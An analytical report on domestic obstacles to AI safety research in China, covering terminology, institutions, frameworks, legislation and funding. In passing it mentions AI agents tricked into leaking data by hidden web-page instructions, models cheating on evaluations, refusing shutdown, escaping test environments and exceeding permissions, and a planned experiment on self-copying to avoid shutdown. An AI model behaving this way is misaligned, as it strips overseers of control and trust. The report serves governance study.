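# Domestic obstacles to AI safety research and governance in China: funding, academic incentives and regulatory constraints

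## The organisations doing AI safety work in China and the meanings of "safety"

AI safety work in China includes technical research, model testing and the drafting of rules, all meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Universities, state-backed laboratories, research institutes under ministries, city-funded institutes, companies and a handful of independent organisations do this work, under several government bodies with overlapping duties. Much of the foreign interest concerns frontier AI safety, the study of severe risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. These risks include help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese literature on them is small but growing fast. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance, counted nearly 15 technical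 papers a month in its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). By mid-2026 its database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

In July 2026, Tsinghua University in Beijing opened an AI safety hub at its College of AI. Tsinghua University (2026) listed the launch ceremony and an international symposium on its Chinese-language news page. The fullest account in English comes from the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who attended. Speakers wanted the hub to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which each bring safety researchers together in one place. They planned to send students abroad and host foreign residents. In their slides, they credited Western groups such as Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and Palisade Research, which has studied whether they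 can copy themselves.

Suppose a team at the hub wants to know whether a Chinese model, running as an agent on a server, would copy itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. The team needs money for salaries and equipment. It also needs staff, which at a university means professors with careers to build and students with degrees to finish. It needs computing power, because the largest Chinese models have around a trillion parameters and are too big to run on a laptop. It needs access to the model, which is easy to get if the model is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters are public, but hard if a company has not released it. It needs permission to run the experiment and publish the result. Finally, it needs reviewers who count the work as a contribution, developers who will change a model because of it, or officials who will act on it. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western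 AI Safety Discourse* (2026) described a warm reception for Western safety essays in Chinese technology media, but readers on WeChat do not award grants or control access to unreleased models.

### The meanings of anquan

Chinese has a single word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and officials, companies and researchers apply it to very different kinds of work.

Regulators most often use "safety" (anquan) to mean content security, which is keeping AI outputs within the state's rules on political and other prohibited material. A standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 main anquan risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, examined sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions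 classify efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as undermining national unity. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for Uyghur cultural preservation, and the two from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none.

Anquan also means cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data against attack. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly among Chinese users. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", in which it used the same word for a concern about content, warning that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

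The Tsinghua team is concerned with "safety" in the sense of frontier AI safety, which also appears in official texts, though less consistently. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued technical guidance with specific tests for bias, privacy violations and political content in generative AI. The guidance also encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, but included no tests for them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese institutions, found that the language on long-term risks disappeared when the committee turned the guidance into a draft national standard, which carries more authority. A company could comply with every anquan test in the draft without checking for loss of control. In September 2024, however, the same committee published a voluntary risk framework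 that discusses loss of control and chemical and biological weapons.

The three kinds of work overlap. A method that stops users from coaxing a forbidden political answer out of a model may also stop them from extracting instructions for a toxin. Tests also mix the categories. FlagEval, an evaluation platform of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, checks both whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it produces material useful for cyberattacks. A high overall score on such a platform is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

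High-level policy is ambiguous in the same way. Communist Party documents call on the country to "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace holds that this phrase has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, a reading that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* adopts. On that reading, China meets the goal when it no longer depends on foreigners for its AI. An official in charge of online content could take "controllable" to mean that a model's answers stay within the rules, while a researcher on loss of control would take it to mean that operators can switch the system off. A model built entirely in China that gives only politically acceptable answers could meet the first two definitions and still resist a shutdown.

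Foreign experts have drawn opposite conclusions from a pledge on anquan that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The signatories committed to red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model with difficult questions to find its faults. Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, took the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers about safeguards against catastrophe. Colville replied that ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the content standard, so they probably judged whether an answer was safe by that standard. Red-teaming fits both readings because what it tests depends on the questions asked. A later version of the pledge better supports Singer's reading. In July 2025 members of a Chinese safety network issued a commitments framework that added the prevention of frontier risks, and its English title contains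 both "security" and "safety", as Wang Miao (汪淼, 2025) reported for the technology site IT Home.

Usage may be shifting further. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists first among its evidence. The host of The Cognitive Revolution considered the cynical reading, that "control" means the state's control over society, and judged it incomplete rather than wrong. People close to the regulators told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that the working definition of safety was still security and control of information, and that loss of control was largely absent from company laboratories' priorities. In the same report, Triolo nevertheless saw the older meaning of anquan, public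 safety and social stability, beginning to widen. In September, Concordia AI (2026) reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. Official vocabulary has changed, but it is less clear how far regulators' daily work has followed.

### The organisations and what they depend on

Five state bodies recur in any account of the field.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main censor of online content, and companies need its review before they offer a generative AI product to the public.
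- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates the technology industry, and it oversees research institutes that test AI models.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology supports research, and together with the Beijing city government it funds the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy. It is marginal in the safety literature, although the head of its innovation centre spoke at the safety plenary of the 2025 Shanghai conference.
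- TC260 writes standards. Its new AI safety group has the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory as chair, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, an MIIT institute and a state security-testing centre, according to Concordia AI. People who use anquan in all three senses thus sit on one committee.

Below these bodies, the organisations that do the work differ in their resources and backing. State-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy train large models, so they have engineers, hardware and model access that a university department lacks. Shanghai AI Laboratory also evaluates models. These laboratories depend on government money, and safety is not their main task. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the Shanghai laboratory's main aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry and technical breakthroughs. Peng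 Cheng Lab supplies computing power to researchers, but its close ties to the military make foreign partners wary.

University groups carry a larger share of the work than they do in the United States, where small, privately funded nonprofits built much of the field. The Cognitive Revolution's host found no comparable nonprofit sector in China and instead met professors on institutional career tracks. Besides the new hub, Tsinghua has the Institute for AI International Governance, which works on policy, and Peking University has a group that publishes on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These groups depend on grants, students, publications and the goodwill of university administrations over which the Communist Party has extensive control. But they are also well placed to influence policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety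 Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China, and several Tsinghua scholars who worry about catastrophic risk advise senior officials.

The best-known tester with ties to a ministry is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within MIIT that has evaluated AI products since 2018. It tests models for gender bias, violent content, breaches of "public order and morality", and "appeals for rights", the last of which may reflect a concern with loss of control. CAICT depends on the ministry for its standing and on companies for products to test. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) described how it invites firms to register for its assessments. Firms probably take part largely because a good score helps sell their products.

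Cities have founded their own institutes. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under the researcher Zeng Yi, works on catastrophic and existential risks and on the autonomy of AI agents. Beijing also has a key laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", the control of systems more capable than people. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads it with two universities, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. But Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. If an institute prevents a disaster, a mayor cannot show that it contributed to any of these, because the disaster never happened.

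Company safety teams work most closely with the most capable models, and they depend on managers who must also ship products. 80,000 Hours' career guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, finds that most of the leading developers have done at least some safety-related work. Graylin and colleagues judge that the laboratories generally treat this work as compliance with government rules rather than as research in its own right. One exception is Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which withheld the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 and gave safety as a reason. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was, to his knowledge, a first for a Chinese laboratory, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

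Concordia AI belongs to none of these groups. It is a social enterprise without the backing of a ministry or university, and much of its reach comes from partnerships. It wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risk with Shanghai AI Laboratory and collected examples of good company practice with CAICT. Many of the larger institutions take part in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks.

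### The limits of the evidence

Concordia AI is also a main source of data on its own field. It publishes the annual *State of AI Safety in China*, keeps the database behind the paper counts, and runs a platform that scores models for risk. Its *Special Edition* covered the 2025 Shanghai conference, where Concordia hosted a forum. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, has argued in *Time* that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States must do the same. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists his article beside the annual report. Concordia has a reason to show a lively and growing field, and it has to stay on working terms with the bodies it describes.

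Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safety against loss of control had stagnated across the models it tests, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold, so its record does not suggest simple promotion. A harder problem is that other accounts rely on Concordia's work, which makes agreement among these sources weaker confirmation than it looks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* used Concordia's publications as one of its search tools, and The Cognitive Revolution took its paper counts from Concordia's database. The counts also depend on a judgment about which papers concern frontier safety, which is difficult because anquan is used in several ways.

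Other evidence comes from conversations. Singer and colleagues held dozens of interviews, but they also surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media items and party documents, so readers can check part of their account. Graylin and his co-authors rely heavily on unnamed people at one conference. The host of The Cognitive Revolution named nobody he met. He paid for his own trip, but Anthropic, an American rival of the Chinese developers, sponsored the episode. MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on AI, compiled its memo to show Chinese willingness to cooperate, so the memo probably leaves out statements to the contrary. Sources can differ even on simple facts. 80,000 Hours, which calls its guide a shallow investigation, dates CnAISDA to 2024, while Singer and colleagues, who studied the network closely, give February 2025.

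### What counts as an obstacle

An obstacle is a constraint whose removal would change what people study or do. Lack of interest does not count. If a laboratory would ignore loss of control over AI even with unlimited funding, full freedom and every career incentive to study it, more money for the subject would change nothing there.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that many Chinese researchers follow the international debate directly, and calls the idea that they do not discuss the subject "quite silly". Lack of interest therefore cannot fully explain the state of AI safety work in China. However, people can recognise a risk without making it a priority. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, accepted that advanced AI could escape human control but rated the problem a medium-to-low priority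 because it considered the event unlikely in the near term. Such judgements can constrain research groups whose funders follow them.

Obstacles fall into four kinds, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What is lacking | How it would appear at a university safety hub | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The team cannot pay staff or run a large model | Money, people, computing power |
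| Reward | The team can do the work, but the work does not help anyone's career | New criteria for jobs, grants and promotion |
| Permission | A rule, or an official's disapproval, keeps the team off the topic | A change in the rule, or a clear signal that the topic is acceptable |
| Authority | The team finds a fault, and the developer may ignore it or refuse access | A legal power to inspect models or to require changes |

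The same complaint can belong to different rows. A team that says it cannot test a certain model may lack servers for an open-weight system, which a grant would fix. If the model is still inside a company, the team lacks authority, and a grant would not help. People seldom say which row they are in. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked a professor with many safety publications whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about AI slipping out of human control. The professor said no, because it was "too political". That answer could reflect an engineer's preference for technical problems, or it could reflect caution about a topic that might bring trouble, which would make it a lack of permission.

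A constraint should count as an obstacle if removing it would change the work, either by itself or together with the removal of other constraints. A group with neither money nor permission, for example, needs both before its work can change. If the definition required each removal to be enough by itself, it would wrongly exclude both constraints. A funding programme with no visible effect therefore does not prove that money was never a problem.

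A harder case is a researcher who has a grant that would cover safety work but spends her time making models more capable. Suppose her university began to count papers on loss of control as highly as papers on model performance. If she then switched to safety work, a lack of reward had kept her from it before. If she carried on because she finds reasoning systems more interesting, or because she thinks loss of control is a distant worry, the system was not holding her back.

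However, she may have chosen capability research as a student because that was where the supervisors and jobs were, and by now she likes it. New criteria wouldn't change her work but might still change what later students choose. The test therefore has to cover a whole field over several years as well as one person in one year. It also has to examine the research itself as well as project titles. Because anquan covers so much, a researcher can answer a new call for safety proposals by redescribing a content filter, and the count of safety projects will rise even though the work hasn't changed.

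## How the state ranks safety against growth

Chinese officials sum up their AI policy by saying that the country gives equal emphasis to development and security. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said this in September 2026 when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). "Security" translates *anquan*, which also means "safety", and here it covers all the word's senses. "Development" mostly means using AI to raise output across the economy.

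The formula sets two goals without specifying how to trade one against the other. Suppose a company's new model tries to copy itself to another server in one test out of fifty. An official who wants to release the model could argue that a country without strong models of its own will never be secure. A colleague who wants to hold it back could argue that an accident would set the whole industry back. Both arguments are consistent with the formula. The outcome depends on which official makes the decision, what legal power that official has to enforce it, and what their superiors reward.

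The state does not always put growth first. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts that in 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. Because those rules chiefly concerned content, the episode shows that Chinese regulators will delay a profitable technology for the sake of anquan in its oldest sense, but not whether they would do the same over a model that resists shutdown.

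### What the leaders have asked for

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of reform for years ahead. Its resolution called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The line appears in a passage on public safety, beside cybersecurity, with no further detail. Concordia AI devoted an issue of its newsletter to what the leadership meant by it.

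Zhuang Rongwen, who headed the CAC, gave his own interpretation that August in an interview summarised in Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. He wanted to strengthen Chinese models and computing capacity, guide the use of AI in different sectors, and maintain "bottom lines" on safety through standards for testing and emergency response. The dangers he mentioned were leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property, none of which involves a model acting against its operators.

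In April 2025, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. He spent much of it on self-reliance in chips and basic software. On risk, he asked for faster work on laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that outsiders see only summaries of such sessions. Her comment appears in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on a public speech Xi gave in Shanghai fifteen months after the session.

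That speech, at the July 2026 World AI Conference, had four main points, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi began with openness and innovation-driven growth, then turned to risk and asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a list similar to his 2025 one. In the same passage he said that AI must remain "always under human control" and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI.

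The speech therefore presented mostly old measures in new wording and a new setting. Arcesati considers it the first known time Xi mentioned "loss of control" (失控) specifically about AI. Xi had raised the idea at a Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general. The ministry's English summary includes the sentence on human control but not the phrase "loss of control". Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, noted that Xi raised the risks early in the speech. She writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it as a formality, and that Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones. Now that the gap has narrowed, they have more reason to care.

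Arcesati is more doubtful and sees no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it, although Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks could refer to flaws in the design of models. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI. A university could pursue that idea through work on education or employment, without testing whether AI systems can be shut down.

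### What the governance frameworks ask for

Officials have put more detail into the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) says one cannot rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. It also lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. In response, it offers principles, general countermeasures and guidelines for developers, service providers and users. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis by the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, compares this version to a declaration.

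Version 2.0 (2025) made the scenario more specific by adding a sudden "leap" in a system's intelligence before it begins to seek power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked to threats to human survival. The document recommended more than thirty measures across a system's life cycle. For example, developers should be able to roll back to an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs and have a kill switch. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw the document as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

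TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The most detailed account of its contents is OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary. The new version adds separate risk categories for AI agents and robots. The drafters analyse reported cases in which models cheated on evaluations and refused commands to shut down. They want each agent to have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, with human approval for high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The document also introduces five grades of risk and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under set conditions with some protection from liability.

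The Tsinghua team from the previous section could cite any of the three versions to justify its self-copying experiment. But version 3.0 also covers threats to the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions, and it classifies supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. A company could therefore spend its whole safety budget on replacing American chips and accurately report that it was addressing a risk in the framework.

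No company has to obey any of these documents. Geopolitechs stresses that the first was not "hard law", and the CAC announced the second as a technical document of TC260. The third is meant to build consensus and improve the country's ability to handle risks, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The frameworks can still lead to binding rules, because committees turn their ideas into national standards and then into rules for particular industries. Rules for agents have moved furthest through this process. In a joint policy issued in May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour. The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.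 Its tests matter more than the wording of version 3.0 because companies would have to meet them.

### Why CAICT gave loss of control a low rank

In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report with an explicit method for ranking AI risks, based on the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology involved. According to ChinAI, its four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance and the ministries of industry and public security. Concordia AI has summarized the results.

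| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Risk already appears in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI |

The lowest grade could include applications that are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and risks of limited scope.

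CAICT thus ranked loss of control below data leaks while accepting that it would be far worse. Ranking by expected harm might reverse that order. If a data leak had a 90% chance of happening in a given year and did one unit of harm, while loss of control had a 0.1% chance and did 10,000 units, their expected harms would be 0.9 and 10 units. With these invented harm figures and the same chance of a leak, the leak would deserve priority only if the chance of loss of control were below 0.009%. CAICT either thinks the chance is tiny or gives likelihood and maturity more weight than this calculation does.

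There is a case for the second approach, because regulators can write a sensible rule about leaks from existing chatbots, whereas a rule for a system nobody has built may target the wrong design. CAICT also asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But research takes years, so if funders wait until loss of control looks likely, methods for preventing it may not be ready in time.

CAICT's tests have followed similar priorities. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's appeals for power and its hostility to humanity. ChinAI found that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. The November report did include a serious study of misuse, which rated nine of 15 open-source coding models as medium risk and two as high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack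 code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT's method favours work on cyberattacks because they are severe and already feasible.

Under the same method, loss of control should rank higher once incidents make it look more likely. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the CAC, described such incidents at a press conference in Beijing on 1 September 2026. She said models from several technology giants had escaped test environments, exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems outside, and she called for a high degree of vigilance against "extreme loss of control". This senior regulator was treating the risk as one that had begun to appear. However, her statement did not revise the ranking by CAICT, which has a different parent ministry.

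She said AI was lowering the barriers to entry in biology and genetics, which could lead to breaches of research ethics, but she did not warn about weapons. She listed this concern under misuse, between illegal online content and the loss of traditional jobs. She separately accused certain countries of technological hegemony and of publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models. A Chinese laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model has to publish its findings amid such accusations.

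### The AI law that has not arrived

In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for an "AI Law". Such a law could give regulators powers over developers that TC260, a standards committee, cannot give them. The government's statements since then show that it has moved slowly on the law.

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 with a clause that expresses support for both AI development and safety but adds no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that in March the standing committee of the national legislature promised only further research on AI legislation. In May the State Council went further and promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. But AI is not among the 14 draft laws that the State Council intended to submit that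 year, according to the translated plan in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission promised faster progress on AI legislation in July (ITHome, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026) and again on 3 November, when China still had no national AI law (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

Two scholars at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences disagree about the delay. Zhi Zhenfeng defends it in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He prefers quick rules for particular uses of AI, followed by a general law once legislators understand the technology, its applications and the results of existing regulation. He argues that a general law passed too early would consist of empty principles. He wants the eventual law to give innovation a prominent place and remove obstacles to the industry.

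His colleague Zhou Hui rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. In an essay summarised by Concordia AI, Zhou describes the present system as a patchwork with unclear authority and weak enforcement. He led one of two groups of legal scholars who have written model AI laws. The law he proposes would cover AI from design and training to retirement, whereas many existing rules apply only when a company offers a service to the public. Once such a law was in place, he would also let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of a particular technology in an extreme case, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed.

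Even Zhi's more cautious programme would make it easier for regulators to enforce requirements for safety assessments, transparency and the registration of algorithms, by moving them from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. A statute could also protect whistleblowers. If an engineer told the CAC that her employer had hidden a failed shutdown test, a voluntary framework could not stop the company from dismissing her, but a law could forbid it and give her a remedy in court.

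The missing law is therefore ambiguous evidence of the state's priorities, since officials might delay it because they care only about growth or because they share Zhi's view that nobody yet knows what it should contain. Official wording is better evidence. The government's plans refer to the "healthy development" of AI, and in Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) the vice minister of justice presented the legislation as support for technological innovation.

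### What local officials gain from AI

City and provincial leaders decide much of what happens in practice, because they provide AI companies with offices, some computing power and introductions to senior officials. Their superiors reportedly judge them on jobs, tax base, innovation and stability. Graylin and colleagues add that local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. A city that owns part of a developer loses money if a safety review delays the developer's next model.

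These measures leave some room for safety work. A new institute with papers and patents counts as innovation, which may be partly why Beijing has supported several. Leaders also have a reason to prevent harms that the public would notice, such as fraud with faked voices or a leak of medical records, because they want stability. Research on whether models hide their abilities from testers does little for that goal, because the public has not yet felt the danger.

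Alvin Graylin, who reported the four measures, cites no official scoring sheet. Weights may differ between cities, and some cities could have a measure for AI safety that he does not mention. But his account fits the behaviour he observed, including the rapid spread of municipal incubators and AI training programmes.

### Does growth keep safety work marginal?

Many accounts of Chinese AI policy rest on an argument that runs roughly as follows.

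1. China's leaders want growth from AI more than they want protection from its extreme risks.
2. When the two conflict, officials choose growth.
3. Frontier safety work does conflict with growth, since it takes money, staff and time away from building and selling models.
4. Researchers and companies follow the officials' priorities.
5. Frontier safety work therefore stays marginal.

The claim that China's leaders put growth ahead of safety has good support. Xi put innovation ahead of risk in Shanghai, and Beijing has spent 2026 pushing AI into every industry. When American executives called for a slower pace that September, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, complained of fearmongering one Monday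 and called for stronger safeguards against loss of control the next day. Chinese officials evidently find safeguards easier to support than a slowdown. But Schaefer, who heads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks the leadership is planning a decade ahead and will accept tighter rules and slower model releases now for a stronger position later. Leaders with that outlook could put growth first and still do a good deal for safety.

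It is harder to show that officials choose growth whenever it conflicts with safety. The chatbot delays of 2023 are a clear exception, although they were over content. A similar delay because a model had evaded its operators would be strong evidence against this claim, but the Reuters article, which The Standard and CNA both carried, describes no such delay.

Safety research can support growth, which makes the supposed conflict between them the weakest part of the argument. Wang told reporters that AI's unreliability severely limits its use where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital or power company will not give an agent access to its systems if the agent might exceed its permissions, so research that prevents this also helps sell agents. Safety and growth do conflict when the research has no near-term customer, as with tests for dangers in future models, or when a finding would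 stop a release.

Companies follow official priorities more closely than researchers do. Developers told Graylin that they obey the government's rules and already find them burdensome, so they are unlikely to volunteer for more. Academics have more freedom, and they were publishing a growing number of papers on frontier safety when CAICT published its low ranking of loss of control. The argument is therefore better at explaining why China imposes few binding duties on frontier model developers than at explaining the state of research.

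Graylin and Paul Triolo, who both attended the July 2026 conference, disagreed about how far official priorities had changed. Graylin found that regulators focused on information security and content and paid little attention to chemical or biological misuse. He expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support, and advised foreigners to propose cooperation against criminals and terrorists instead. His reading explains why Zhuang's examples were all ordinary online harms, and why developers treat safety as compliance.

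Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" within a year. He considered Xi's speech groundbreaking and the debate about whether China needs dedicated institutions for frontier safety largely over. He said Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. His reading explains the growth in research and version 3.0's case studies of models that refuse to shut down.

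The two men were partly describing different people. Graylin relied on contacts near the regulators and in company laboratories, while Triolo gave more weight to the speech and to the institutes that evaluate models. Wang's statement, six weeks after the conference, supports Triolo's view because it came from inside the regulator Graylin had described as preoccupied with content. But it does not refute Graylin's account of daily work, because Wang announced no new test or duty. The mandatory standard for agents will be better evidence. Graylin's description will be out of date if the standard requires developers to test whether an agent resists shutdown, and to withhold one that does. If most of the tests concern forbidden content and data leaks, the rules that companies must follow will not reflect the change Triolo saw.

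## Who pays for safety research

By January 2024, China had not made a major state investment in AI safety research through grants, government plans or pilot schemes. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), which cites Concordia AI for this assessment, describes funding as a weak spot. The only new development was in December 2023, when the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, announced a grant programme on the safety and evaluation of generative AI.

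Since then the state has funded safety research under that name, but mostly as a small part of programmes with other aims. Nobody has published a total for this funding. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found that the available statistics do not show how much independent safety groups receive. Funding sources differ in who chooses the topics and how researchers may spend the money.

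### Grants from the NSFC

The NSFC publishes a list of research directions for its special programmes, and applicants write proposals to fit them. In its 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* identified three such calls for proposals that covered safety, and these included the foundation's first projects on aligning models with human values.

| Money on offer | Directions that cover safety | Safety work the grants can support |
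|---|---|---|
| 3 million yuan in total (about $400,000) | 2 of 6 | Strategies for aligning large models; automated evaluation, including of safety and security |
| 20 million yuan in total (about $2.8 million) | 1 of 11 | Data poisoning, hidden backdoors, adversarial inputs, tests of fairness and reliability |
| 2.6 million yuan per project (about $360,000), with the telecoms company China Unicom | 1 of 19 | Large speech-synthesis models, including their alignment and bias |

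The smallest of these is probably the programme announced in December 2023. If the foundation divided the 3 million yuan equally among the six directions, safety would get 1 million. An equal split of the 20-million-yuan call would give safety about 1.8 million, for a total of roughly 2.8 million yuan ($390,000). The foundation may have divided the money differently.

None of the summaries mentions loss of control. The alignment direction comes closest, since a team could use it to study whether a model obeys a shutdown command. The 20-million call mostly concerns attacks on AI systems by outsiders, such as corrupting the data a model learns from (data poisoning). The NSFC issued similar calls in 2022 and 2023, before alignment appeared in its lists, so this part of its spending was not a response to the newer worry about models acting on their own.

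These are tiny programmes for a foundation that planned to fund nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (Yicai Global, 2026). Its more recent interest in AI has also been in subjects other than safety. *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (University of Marburg, 2026) describes a call centred on AI as a tool for scientific discovery, with many projects applying generative AI to fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. Individual grants in that call were also modest, so a small grant does not by itself show that the foundation considers a subject unimportant.

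Counting only the special calls also understates what the NSFC spends on safety research. Under its General Program, researchers propose their own topics. A professor with a grant for "trustworthy machine learning" can pay a student to study deception in language models, and a search of the project list for "alignment" would miss it. An accurate total would require reading what each project produced.

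### What one grant buys

If the 3-million-yuan call were split equally, each research direction would get 500,000 yuan. Suppose the Tsinghua team wins that amount for its self-copying experiment. The prices below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

If a junior researcher costs 250,000 yuan a year, including overheads, the whole grant pays for two researcher-years. If the team rents computing power instead, it needs enough memory to hold the model. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Sixteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each provide 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the calculations. At 15 yuan per processor per hour, the set costs 240 yuan an hour, so the grant would pay for about 2,080 hours, or 87 days of continuous use.

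If the team can run 20 trials at once and each takes an hour, 1,000 trials take 50 hours rather than 87 days and cost 12,000 yuan. A model that copies itself in one trial out of fifty would do so about 20 times, which is enough to study. The team can spend nearly all its money on people.

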